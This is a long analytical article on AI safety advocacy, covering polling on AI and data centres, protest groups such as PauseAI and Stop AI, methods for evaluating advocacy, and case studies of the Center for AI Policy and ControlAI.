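In CNBC's poll, 32 per cent opposed a pause, twice the share in Verasight's. The questions differed, so this doesn't show that support fell. Verasight began by telling people that "some experts" had proposed the idea, which makes agreeing sound sensible. The pause in CNBC's question depended on Congress, and anyone who expects Congress to do nothing might have understood it as permanent. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for this kind of restriction and would have liked to find high support, but its result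 is close to Verasight's.

Unlike the other three questions, the one in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) mentioned a trade-off. It asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. But few people object to care in general, and the same voters split over who should oversee AI: 28 per cent chose the industry itself, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. A group lobbying for a federal law therefore can't count everyone who chose careful development as a supporter.

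Fewer people see a high risk of human extinction from AI, the fear that motivates many AI safety organisations, than of hacking or job losses. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent a high risk of many lost jobs, and 33 per cent a high risk of human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. A third of the public is still a large share for an idea that most politicians would not have mentioned in 2022.

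### How much voters care

An issue's salience is the weight voters give it. Politicians can safely ignore a view that 80 per cent of people hold if it affects hardly anyone's vote.

Polls taken around the 2026 midterms seem to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove the vote of just 1 per cent, putting it last on his list (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

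Much of the gap comes from how the pollsters asked. NBC asked voters to rate data centres separately from other issues, and a voter can call any number of issues crucial. In a separate survey, the AP Voter Poll, more than half of voters called government corruption crucial (Boston 25 News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). Buchanan's figure, by contrast, shows what mattered most to voters when AI was compared with all other issues. In the CBS exit poll, over half of voters called data centres a major factor (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026), but when they had to pick one top issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Before the election, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) also found the economy, health care and the war in Iran at the top.

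Views on data centres are also a poor proxy for views on AI safety. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about having a data centre in their community, and 65 per cent were opposed. When people explained their views in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its makers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). If the 23 per cent in NBC's poll had the same mix of reasons, only about 3 per cent of all voters (0.23 × 0.13) would have treated data centres as crucial because they distrusted AI. This rough guess brings the two pollsters' results much closer together.

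Low salience matters less when voters decide a question directly. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests that affected data centres. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said in a *Newsweek* webinar, which Mills wrote up, that Democrats and Republicans voted similarly in the areas that passed restrictions. An AI safety organisation could try a ballot measure in a state that allows citizens to propose laws. Its proposal would need to be as easy for voters to grasp as a data centre next door, and developers would probably spend heavily against it.

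Senior congressional staff have seen little electoral pressure over AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6 per cent named AI or data centres, while 93 per cent named inflation and the cost of living. They answered before the summer's hacking incidents, so some may have changed their minds.

Even so, the polls are useful to advocates. Buchanan's respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, health insurers and drug makers, even though AI hadn't decided their votes. A legislator who already wants to regulate AI can therefore do so without much fear of her voters, though the polls give a reluctant legislator much less reason to change her mind. The New Mexico experiment also found that legislators respond to good data on what their own districts think about a particular bill.

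### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

Protest groups hope to make the public care more. PauseAI doesn't allow its members to break the law, and its demonstrations are usually small. The movement's largest march, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". PauseAI has gained press coverage and meetings with politicians, but no government has adopted the pause it wants.

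Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, demands a permanent ban on superhuman AI. Its members use civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

In September 2025 a handful of activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence, targeting companies rather than governments. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London to get the company to say it would stop developing more advanced models if its rivals did too. A short PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and he thought pressing a company meant turning up every day and "actually being annoying". The strikes drew media and online attention, but no developer stopped work. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development a year later, after a summer of AI hacking incidents,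 which explain his timing far better than the strikes do.

Confrontational protest carries a risk for the rest of the field. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after its security staff and the authorities warned of a threat, allegedly from a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements condemning violence. An allegation against one person is not evidence about the other members, the vast majority of whom reject violence, but reporters soon asked what it meant for AI safety activism as a whole.

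### Do radicals help or harm moderates?

Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's most confrontational members do to its moderates. Cathy Rogers, of the British research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that confrontation can raise an issue's profile for everyone, but that violence can leave the whole movement "tarnished".

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the second group's aims and tactics were and kept the moderate group the same. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such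 as destroying property, but not when it had radical aims. The radical tactics made the moderate group look less radical by comparison, so participants identified with it more.

PauseAI combines a radical aim with lawful tactics, and its supporters often argue that demanding a pause makes milder rules look reasonable. These experiments do not support that argument, because a radical aim did not help moderate groups. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the radical tactics that did help.

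Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, but they are weaker evidence about AI politics. Participants gave their opinions right after reading about two clearly separate groups, whereas a voter who has never heard of any AI safety organisation may not distinguish a think tank from Stop AI. The experiments measured attitudes, so they leave out consequences such as injuries, prosecutions and loss of access to officials. They also give a group little reason to become the radical one, and in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movements that used them.

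*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) studied a real protest in which the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for the moderate environmental group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

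This design is more realistic but has no control group. The COP27 climate summit opened the day before the motorway protests began and could have improved people's opinion of any environmental group. People who follow the news closely would also have heard more about both organisations. Some of the researchers, including Rogers, worked at Social Change Lab, which favours public movements. This is a reason to repeat the study rather than dismiss it. The larger problem in applying the result to AI is that Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades. No AI safety organisation is nearly as well known, so people shocked by a protest might not know which moderate group to support.

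Social Change Lab also credits Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021, with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. Insulate Britain said it had failed, but more moderate groups then made progress, and policy changed. But energy prices were rising sharply at the time, which gave the government a separate reason to support insulation.

### The 3.5 per cent figure

Campaigners often cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's 2013 claim that no campaign had failed once 3.5 per cent of the population was actively taking part. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, or 8,000 times the attendance at PauseAI's largest march.

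Chenoweth's 3.5% figure comes from data on campaigns to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. Critics such as Kyle Matthews, who wrote about Extinction Rebellion's use of the figure in 2020, object that it is weak evidence about changing a policy in a democracy. Chenoweth also published cautions that year, listing two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, and describing the figure as a rule of thumb drawn from past cases. Many campaigns had succeeded without 3.5% of the population taking part. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because people are more willing to join a revolution that is about to win.

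The figure is therefore almost useless for AI campaigns. PauseAI wouldn't need millions of people to get a law passed, and might not succeed even with them.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) is more relevant. It studies the Tea Party, an American conservative movement, by comparing places where it rained on the day of the movement's first big national rallies, in April 2009, with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain kept protesters at home regardless of local politics. Where it stayed dry, the movement became stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. This is strong evidence that protest can change policy. But the Tea Party turned out hundreds of thousands of people on one day and could threaten Republican politicians in primaries, and PauseAI can't yet do either.

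### The dispute over a mass movement

Social Change Lab's 2025 report criticises most AI safety advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It argues that social movements suit a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably, because they can press companies and governments for the caution the public already wants. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, adds that some people in AI safety trust certain developers too much, although all the leading ones are in the same race. The fate of Biden's executive order on AI supports their case, because experts helped write it but few voters had a reason to defend it when Trump revoked it.

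Leicht made the opposite argument in September 2025. Transformer reports that he thought other causes would probably capture an AI safety movement, which would then "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable or misguided proposals. He also feared that officials would associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, similarly expected passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem to overwhelm any alliance. He gave the example of data centres' water use, on which AI safety researchers and other critics of AI often disagree.

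The surveys partly support Leicht's argument about capture. If more people oppose data centres for environmental reasons than because they distrust AI, a movement that recruits them will have many members who raise concerns about water use. The advertisements linking preemption to murders and school shootings also show that a safety group can obscure its own subject when it looks for a popular message.

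Rogers replies that experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. She thinks climate groups cooperated despite their differences because they shared one goal, and that critics of AI might find one too if they met regularly, though she isn't sure they could. De Simone answers that PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions, so a nurse who fears for her job and a researcher who fears extinction can march for the same thing. The National Walkout to Freeze AI brought together nurses, feminists and climate activists in a similar way.

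Such an alliance might not survive a partial victory, however. If Congress offered retraining for workers and limits on data centres' water and electricity use, but no rules for the most advanced models, many of the nurses and climate activists would have what they wanted. Leicht's objection is strongest if they would then stop campaigning, while de Simone's answer holds if they would keep demanding the pause. Researchers could already look for signs of this in which demands broad coalitions drop first when they negotiate over state bills.

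Both sides worry about polarisation, which de Simone thinks has damaged the climate movement. AI isn't yet associated with either American party. In Labow's report, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it well, and Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent agreed with neither party's AI policies. But many Democrats campaigned against data centres in 2026, and CBS News found that most voters who opposed having one nearby backed Democrats. A movement that recruits mainly through opposition to data centres could therefore unintentionally become a Democratic one. Staying out of public debate wouldn't prevent this, since politicians in both parties were already campaigning on AI.

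There is little sign so far that protesters have discredited the experts. A month after the OpenAI lockdown, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and British lawmakers kept signing ControlAI's statement in 2026. But officials who quietly avoid a group leave no public record, so Leicht could still be right. A researcher could test his claim by telling a random half of a sample of congressional staff about Stop AI's blockades, then asking all of them whether they would meet a particular think tank. This would be more useful than another survey of the public, because Leicht is mainly concerned with what officials think.

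Researchers could also test whether protest makes voters care more about AI. If the walkout had rallies in enough cities, the rainfall method could show whether larger crowds changed local opinion or how members of Congress voted. A monthly survey that asked people to name their most important issue would show whether more of them name AI after protests or only after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. If only incidents have an effect, protest groups would do better to save most of their money and volunteers for the weeks after the next incident.

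## How advocacy is evaluated

Funders have to make decisions before such studies are available. A donor with $1 million to spend on AI policy may have to choose this year between a think tank, a lobbying group and a protest group. All three can list achievements, but none can show what would have happened without its work. Evaluators approach this problem in several ways, each of which relies on at least one guess about which a supporter and a sceptic could disagree widely.

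### Why advocacy resists measurement

Advocacy is harder to evaluate than a service such as a food bank, which can count the meals it serves. An advocacy group may go years without a result, and when one comes, many others have usually worked for it too. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article by the political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compares two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform and of a cap on carbon emissions both spent many years and a lot of money on research, media work and winning over businesses. In 2010 Congress passed a health care law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly due to luck.

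In *A shield not a sword*, a 2023 interview by Firetail, a consultancy that evaluates advocacy, Teles compared the work to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. A group has to be prepared, but whether it succeeds depends mostly on chance. Suppose a good group has a 5 per cent chance of winning a major law each year, and a mediocre group 2.5 per cent. After ten years, the good group would still have a 60 per cent chance of having won nothing, compared with 78 per cent for the mediocre one, so a funder would learn very little about a group's quality from a decade without a win.

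Much of the work is also hidden, as with CeSIA's private memos. Groups change their goals too. The campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution failed to get the amendment adopted, but courts later granted much of what it wanted. An evaluator who judges a group by its original goal may penalize it for adapting sensibly, while one who lets the group choose a new goal afterwards will rarely find a failure.

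Interim goals are a less useful measure of progress than they seem. Teles and Schmitt point out that a modest law can satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or alert opponents to a threat. California's SB 53 could therefore lead to stricter rules or prevent them. Judgments of success also depend on when the evaluation takes place. Biden's executive order on AI would have looked like a major success in 2024 and a much smaller one after Trump revoked it.

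Groups under pressure to show progress may resort to what Teles calls "vanity metrics", such as downloads and retweets. ControlAI's supporters sent more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers, by Andrea's count, but the messages came from about 30,000 people. The number of senders is a better measure of how many people cared enough to act, but neither figure measures how lawmakers reacted.

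### Judging organisations instead of campaigns

Because single results reveal so little, Teles and Schmitt suggest that funders judge the advocates instead. A good organisation, in their view, attracts able people, understands its opponents and changes its tactics when they stop working. They call this ability to adapt "strategic capacity". For example, phone calls to Congress once showed that a group had mass support, but they lost most of their influence when everyone started making them. Teles and Schmitt also want funders to judge all their grants together over many years, since a few successes may make up for many failures.

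A good evaluator has been compared to an intelligence analyst, who pieces together a picture from incomplete and sometimes dishonest sources. The evaluator follows the politics closely, reads what the groups produce and asks people in the field whom they trust. This can reveal things that are hard to see in numbers. For example, a group that keeps losing its young staff to more prominent organisations may look badly run when it is in fact training people for the whole field.

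The funder risks rewarding reputation. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that rivals may judge a group too harshly, friends may judge it too generously, and all advocates have reasons to exaggerate their own importance. The problem is probably worse in AI safety because the field is small. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, cites an estimate of about 500 people in roughly 45 non-technical organisations. If five of these people praise a think tank, they may all be repeating what they heard from the same person. Reputation can also reinforce itself when a grant from a respected funder makes a group look good to the next one.

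An evaluator who relies on judgement should at least write it down in a form that others can check. Professional evaluators replying in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agreed that advocacy is hard to evaluate, but said they help clients state their assumptions early and later check which were wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, also published there, offers funders a framework of nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, to use alongside expert opinion. Both approaches still require judgement, but a funder who predicted that a senator would champion a bill can later find out whether she did.

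Teles is less opposed to measurement than the 2011 article might suggest. He told Firetail that he is not "a complete measurement nihilist" and approves of groups measuring things to improve their own work, but he worries that such measurement turns into an audit once a donor sees it.

### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, an evaluation specialist, developed contribution analysis for cases where nobody can run an experiment. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, argues that evaluators can still reach a credible conclusion by checking the group's theory of change, its account of how its work should lead to the result, and by considering other influences. Suppose a think tank claims that it got a 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents into a state bill. An evaluator would follow six steps:

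1. Define the question, including what kind of contribution would count.
2. Write out the theory of change and its rivals. The think tank may have briefed an aide, who passed its memo to the senator. Or the senator may have been reacting to a hacking incident.
3. Collect evidence on each step, such as meeting notes and successive drafts of the bill.
4. Assemble the story and find its weakest link.
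5. Look for more evidence on that link, perhaps by interviewing the aide.
6. Revise the story.

According to BetterEvaluation's guide *Contribution analysis*, these steps work best as a loop, so an evaluator may repeat some of them several times. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* quotes Befani and Mayne, who say it is reasonable to conclude that the work made a difference if the evidence confirms each step and the evaluator has accounted for the other main influences.

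Saying that a group "made a difference" to a bill doesn't necessarily mean the bill would have been different without it. If ten groups send the same aide similar memos and she uses all of them, each group could show a complete chain from its memo to the bill, although the bill would have come out the same if any one of them had sent nothing. A group can also keep revising its story until it fits the facts, so an evaluator should keep the first version to let readers see what changed.

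### Process tracing

Evaluators who use process tracing work out what evidence they would expect to find if each rival explanation were true, then look for it. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, advises evaluators to test narrow claims. "This group influenced the policy" is too vague to disprove, unlike a claim that officials used a particular memo to write a particular section.

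For each piece of evidence, the evaluator estimates the chance of finding it if the claim is true and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. The first three columns of the table give examples from Befani. The last two show how the probability that a claim is true changes from a starting value of 50 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Claim's probability if found | Claim's probability if not found |
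|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo and the policy broadly agree | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| They share large amounts of identical text | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| The group gave officials confidential drafts | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |

Evaluators use the term "hoop test" for a check that a true claim of influence should nearly always pass. Passing does little to support the claim, but failing greatly weakens it. Finding a group's exact wording in a policy is a "smoking gun", which strongly supports the claim. Its absence is less damaging than failing a hoop test because officials often rewrite what they borrow. Many claims about influence, such as those that credit the Fabians with old-age pensions, rest only on a hoop test.

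The starting probability matters as well. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a group changed a bill. If it did, its wording would appear in the final text with a probability of 60 per cent, and if it didn't, with a probability of 10 per cent. The evaluator finds the wording. Out of 100 such cases, the group would have changed the bill in 20, and its wording would appear in 12 of those. In the other 80, the wording would appear in eight. So 12 of the 20 bills with the wording are ones the group changed, and the probability rises from 20 to 60 per cent:

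(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

A sceptic could reply that the phrase was already in two other states' bills, so there was a 30 per cent chance of finding it anyway. It would then appear in 24 of the 80 other cases, and the probability would be only 12 in 36, or 33 per cent. The two people have seen the same bill, but their estimates differ by almost a factor of two. The calculation shows that the difference comes from how common each thinks the phrase was, which they can check.

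The evaluator should also avoid counting related evidence as independent. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the group changed the bill, and then an aide thanks the group for its help. If the aide had an 80 per cent chance of sending thanks if the group changed the bill, and a 40 per cent chance, out of politeness, if it didn't, the message raises the evaluator's estimate to 75 per cent. Counting a similar thank-you from the aide's colleague as independent evidence would raise it to 86 per cent. But the colleague may have been copying the aide, in which case the estimate should stay at 75 per cent.

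Befani warns that evaluators tend to underestimate how easily the evidence could have arisen without the influence of the group they favour. They may forget that another organisation published a similar report, or trust a friendly official who says the group was crucial. She therefore recommends being suspicious when someone with a stake in the answer says the evidence could hardly have arisen any other way.

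*Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne) combines the two methods, using process tracing to test the steps of a contribution story. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) describes how evaluators applied this kind of reasoning to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. But an evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that a group influenced a law still doesn't know how much the influence mattered. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from IIED, a London research institute, states that the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect.

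### Expected value

A funder choosing between grants needs some idea of that net effect. One approach is to multiply the value of success by the amount the campaign raises its probability, then divide by the cost. If a $2 million campaign raises the chance of passing a law worth $500 million by 2 percentage points, the expected benefit is $10 million, a return of 5 to 1. The campaign breaks even at 0.4 points, and at 0.2 points the expected benefit is only $1 million, a return of 0.5 to 1.

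A funder will never observe how much a campaign changed a law's chance of passing. The funder sees only whether the law passed, and either outcome is possible whether the effect was 2 percentage points, 0.2 points or zero. In principle, a researcher could estimate the effect by comparing many bills with and without campaigns. If similar laws pass 10 per cent of the time without a campaign and 12 per cent of the time with one, the researcher would need about 3,800 randomly chosen bills of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 0.2-point effect would take about 360,000 of each. No legislature produces nearly enough comparable bills for either test.

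Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether the campaign is an excellent investment or a waste of money, and no result will show who was right. The law's value is also a guess, and the campaign's effect could be negative. If the campaign raises the chance of a good law by 2 percentage points but also raises the chance of an equally harmful one by 1 point, the return falls from 5:1 to 2.5:1.

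The method also doesn't help funders choose between campaigns to prevent extinction, because almost any of them could claim to break even. If a law were worth $500 billion, a $2 million campaign would only need to raise the law's chance of passing by 0.0004 percentage points to break even. The method can still be useful for comparing two campaigns for the same law, because the law's value cancels out.

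### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress to license the most powerful AI models and have independent auditors evaluate them. In about two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff and organised eight briefings that reached more than 150 people. They also drafted model bills on easier subjects, including whistleblower protection and cybersecurity. CAIP closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money, and former staff concede they don't really know whether their work made a difference.

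The best evidence of influence is that CAIP proposed edits to three draft bills and the offices accepted them. One edit expanded the powers of a safety office. An evaluator could check such a claim by comparing the drafts before and after the edit, although an edit changes policy only if the bill becomes law. Three edits from 406 meetings is about one for every 135, but most of the meetings had other purposes, such as introducing staff to the subject. Weaker evidence comes from Representative Tom Kean Jr., who wrote to the heads of AI companies after CAIP endorsed him. His language echoed a questionnaire CAIP sent to candidates, but this is evidence of influence only if the phrasing was unusual.

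CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that funders were spending too much on research and too little on advocacy. He made an exception for research into political strategy, such as what particular senators and their advisers want. He thought only Congress could both reliably overrule the AI companies and make decisions that would last long enough to matter. He did not think the quality of proposals was the bottleneck, because he estimated that the average congressional staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so even good proposals would fail unless someone brought them to the right offices.

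People who knew the funding side gave several reasons for not supporting CAIP. Some said it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that two members of the founding team had left early after disagreements about strategy. Other reasons applied to advocacy in general. One was that a weak group might use up the limited time officials have for AI safety. Another was that lobbying could make the subject partisan or lead to a bad law that would be hard to repeal, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only money.

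The concern that advocacy wastes officials' time is plausible but unproven. Representative Bill Foster attended a CAIP event where researchers demonstrated AI risks, and has since gone to other events on AI safety. This suggests that one group can make an official more interested in the next group's work, but Foster may already have been interested. The risk of bad laws is a more serious concern, though it applies mostly to ambitious proposals such as licensing. A group could reduce this risk by writing an expiry date into its bill.

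Critics of the funders also suspected a financial motive, since some funders have had a stake in AI companies that CAIP wanted to restrain. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety work, did support CAIP. A funder may also have declined to support CAIP because it sincerely trusted some developers more than CAIP did.

CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence about the value of lobbying. A funder who thought lobbying was extremely valuable could still have turned down a group with these management problems. Former staff report that nobody they consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good, though few people who did think so would have told them.

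### Research or advocacy?

The head of CeSIA makes a broader version of Green-Lowe's argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He acknowledges that he has an interest, since his think tank does this kind of work. He cites an estimate of 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and believes most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

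These figures are decent evidence that few people raise catastrophic risks with governments, although a word search will miss some who use other terms. They don't show that another advocate would achieve more than another researcher. The field needs many more advocates than researchers if one good draft law can be used in a hundred meetings, but the present ratio could be about right if it takes ten failed projects to produce one reliable safety test. Governments have also used the results of research, such as the testing methods that METR brought to Britain's AI Safety Institute.

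The essay's best argument is that companies are ignoring safety measures that researchers already agree on, so they may ignore new ideas too. But this argument supports only some kinds of advocacy. If companies ignore a measure because it is expensive, finding a cheaper version may do more good than explaining the measure to officials again.

He also wants funders to stop treating groups with the same message as wasteful duplication. He argues that people need to hear a message repeatedly, citing a study in which long doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. This fits the experiments in which a single briefing did not win legislators' support. But a funder could just as well conclude from such small effects that meetings are a poor use of money. To choose between these readings, someone would have to test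 whether a third or fourth meeting achieves more than the first.

He proposes judging AI governance work by "minds moved", using four levels for policymakers: knowing that serious people are worried, being convinced, pushing for safety, and doing so at some personal sacrifice. He counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI with human-level abilities, but only about three at the highest level. This is a better measure than publications because it tracks changes in the people advocacy is meant to influence. The top level is the most useful, since a politician is unlikely to make a political sacrifice just to be polite to a lobbyist. Incidents also change policymakers' minds, so a group can't take credit for every change.

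Estimates of how much money advocacy receives are very rough. By one estimate, direct lobbying receives about 2.5 per cent of all AI safety funding, or $20 million of perhaps $800 million a year, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 per cent. This is consistent with the estimate of 3.6 researchers per advocate, because that estimate covers only governance, while much of the $800 million pays for technical research. Tax law also lowers lobbying's share, because many foundations and donor-advised funds can't easily give to 501(c)(4) organisations.

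### Counting ControlAI's supporters

Most of the public evidence on ControlAI is the number of lawmakers who have signed its statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares ControlAI's British campaign with eight others and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient, with 125 signatures in 16 months. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, wrote the comparison. They disclosed this connection and that ControlAI had commented on a draft.

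The comparison looks less favourable when it includes only members of the Westminster Parliament, because 32 of ControlAI's 125 supporters sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The rates below are calculated from the comparison's figures.

| Campaign | Lawmakers signed | Staff working on Parliament | Signed per year | Signed per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
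| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 in 16 months | About 3 | 94 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 in 16 months | About 3 | 70 | 23 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 in 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 in 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 in 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |

On these figures, Zero Hour was about as efficient as ControlAI, and possibly more so. ControlAI's result is still impressive for a new group with an unfamiliar subject, because Zero Hour had over 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs and a cause that Parliament already knew well. A funder who chose campaigns by signatures per employee would have rejected the Big Ask, which was by far the least efficient campaign in the table but got the law it wanted, the Climate Change Act 2008.

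Of the politicians ControlAI met who did not already support it, about 48.5 per cent went on to sign. Those who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, so the rate for Parliament as a whole would be lower. Recruitment also seems to have slowed. ControlAI had gained more than 110 supporters by January 2026, about eight a month, but added at most 15 in the next three months.

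How much a signature means depends on what it commits the signatory to. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national security, which was unusual for an MP to say in 2024. But it asks Britain to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A Labour MP who signed was asking a Labour government to keep that promise, and did not have to support a ban.

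A harder test came in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026). Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that it was not the right approach. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was due to be debated next on 13 November but was unlikely to get much further without the government's support.

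The bill also shows why an evaluator has to choose carefully which claim about influence to test. ControlAI almost certainly determined the bill's wording. It is harder to tell how much ControlAI contributed to the support of 70 lawmakers, because the summer's AI hacking incidents were still recent. Those incidents came too late to explain the 110 signatures ControlAI had collected by January, but they may have made some lawmakers willing to go further in September, when ControlAI had a bill ready.

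Evidence from Canada makes it more likely that the briefings themselves matter. One ControlAI staff member met 100 lawmakers there in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. If British lawmakers had signed only because their country hosted the Bletchley summit, the same method should have achieved little in Canada. However, the account of what led to the hearings is ControlAI's own.

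The campaign still lacks support from ministers. Companies and other supporters of the AI industry had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and late 2025, while ControlAI had about one. The government also rejected a proposal for a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI had helped Sobel draft one version in March, and Lord Clement-Jones later proposed another, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

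The Torchbearer members think that further funding for ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. They could be right, but they don't estimate how much the campaign has changed the chance of any law, or what each signature cost. Their comparison supports the narrower conclusion that ControlAI is good at persuading backbenchers to sign a statement.

### How funders judge AI policy groups

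Funders of AI safety work differ in how they judge groups and in which groups they will consider. Open Philanthropy has described its approach as "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures in the hope of a few very large successes. Teles and Schmitt recommend a similar approach. Hits-based giving also makes any single grant hard to criticise, because the funder expects most grants to fail.

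The Survival and Flourishing Fund has asked several advisers to estimate how much good additional money would do for each applicant, and then combined their answers. This makes disagreements visible and lets one enthusiastic adviser secure a grant for an unpopular group, although the advisers can still share friends and sources. The fund has supported several lobbying organisations, including CAIP, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund.

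Founders Pledge, which researches charities for donors, judges them partly by results that are easy to check, such as the share of Horizon fellows who stay in public service. As of 2025 it did not fund 501(c)(4) organisations. Its list therefore includes research institutes and fellowships but few groups that mainly lobby, however good they are.

A missing recommendation does not imply a bad review. Evaluators may favour what they understand best. By one estimate from the advocacy side, the major AI safety funders employ four times as many academic researchers as people with advocacy experience. Someone who has spent years judging papers can easily spot a weak one, but may find it harder to tell whether a lobbyist is good or merely confident.

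Published grant descriptions rarely include a forecast that an outsider could later check. Funders have some good reasons for this, since a public forecast could embarrass a group or help its opponents. But funders could record forecasts privately and publish their overall accuracy after a few years.

### What to record before a campaign begins

A group can make a later evaluation much more informative by spending a few days on its records before it contacts anyone. It should write down:

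- The exact result it wants, the deadline and what would count as failure. "A law that requires outside audits by the end of 2028" is checkable, and "progress on AI safety" isn't.
- The chance of that result with the campaign and without it, as estimated by its own staff and by at least one outsider who doubts the plan.
- The steps that should lead from its work to the result, and the assumption it trusts least.
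- The main rival explanations for success, such as an AI incident or an election, and the evidence that would favour each of them.
- Every official it plans to approach and what that person has already said about AI, so that it doesn't later count existing supporters as converts.
- The full cost, including volunteers' time and work by allied groups.
- Signs of harm, such as offices that stop replying or a party that starts to oppose the proposal, and the point at which it would change course or stop.

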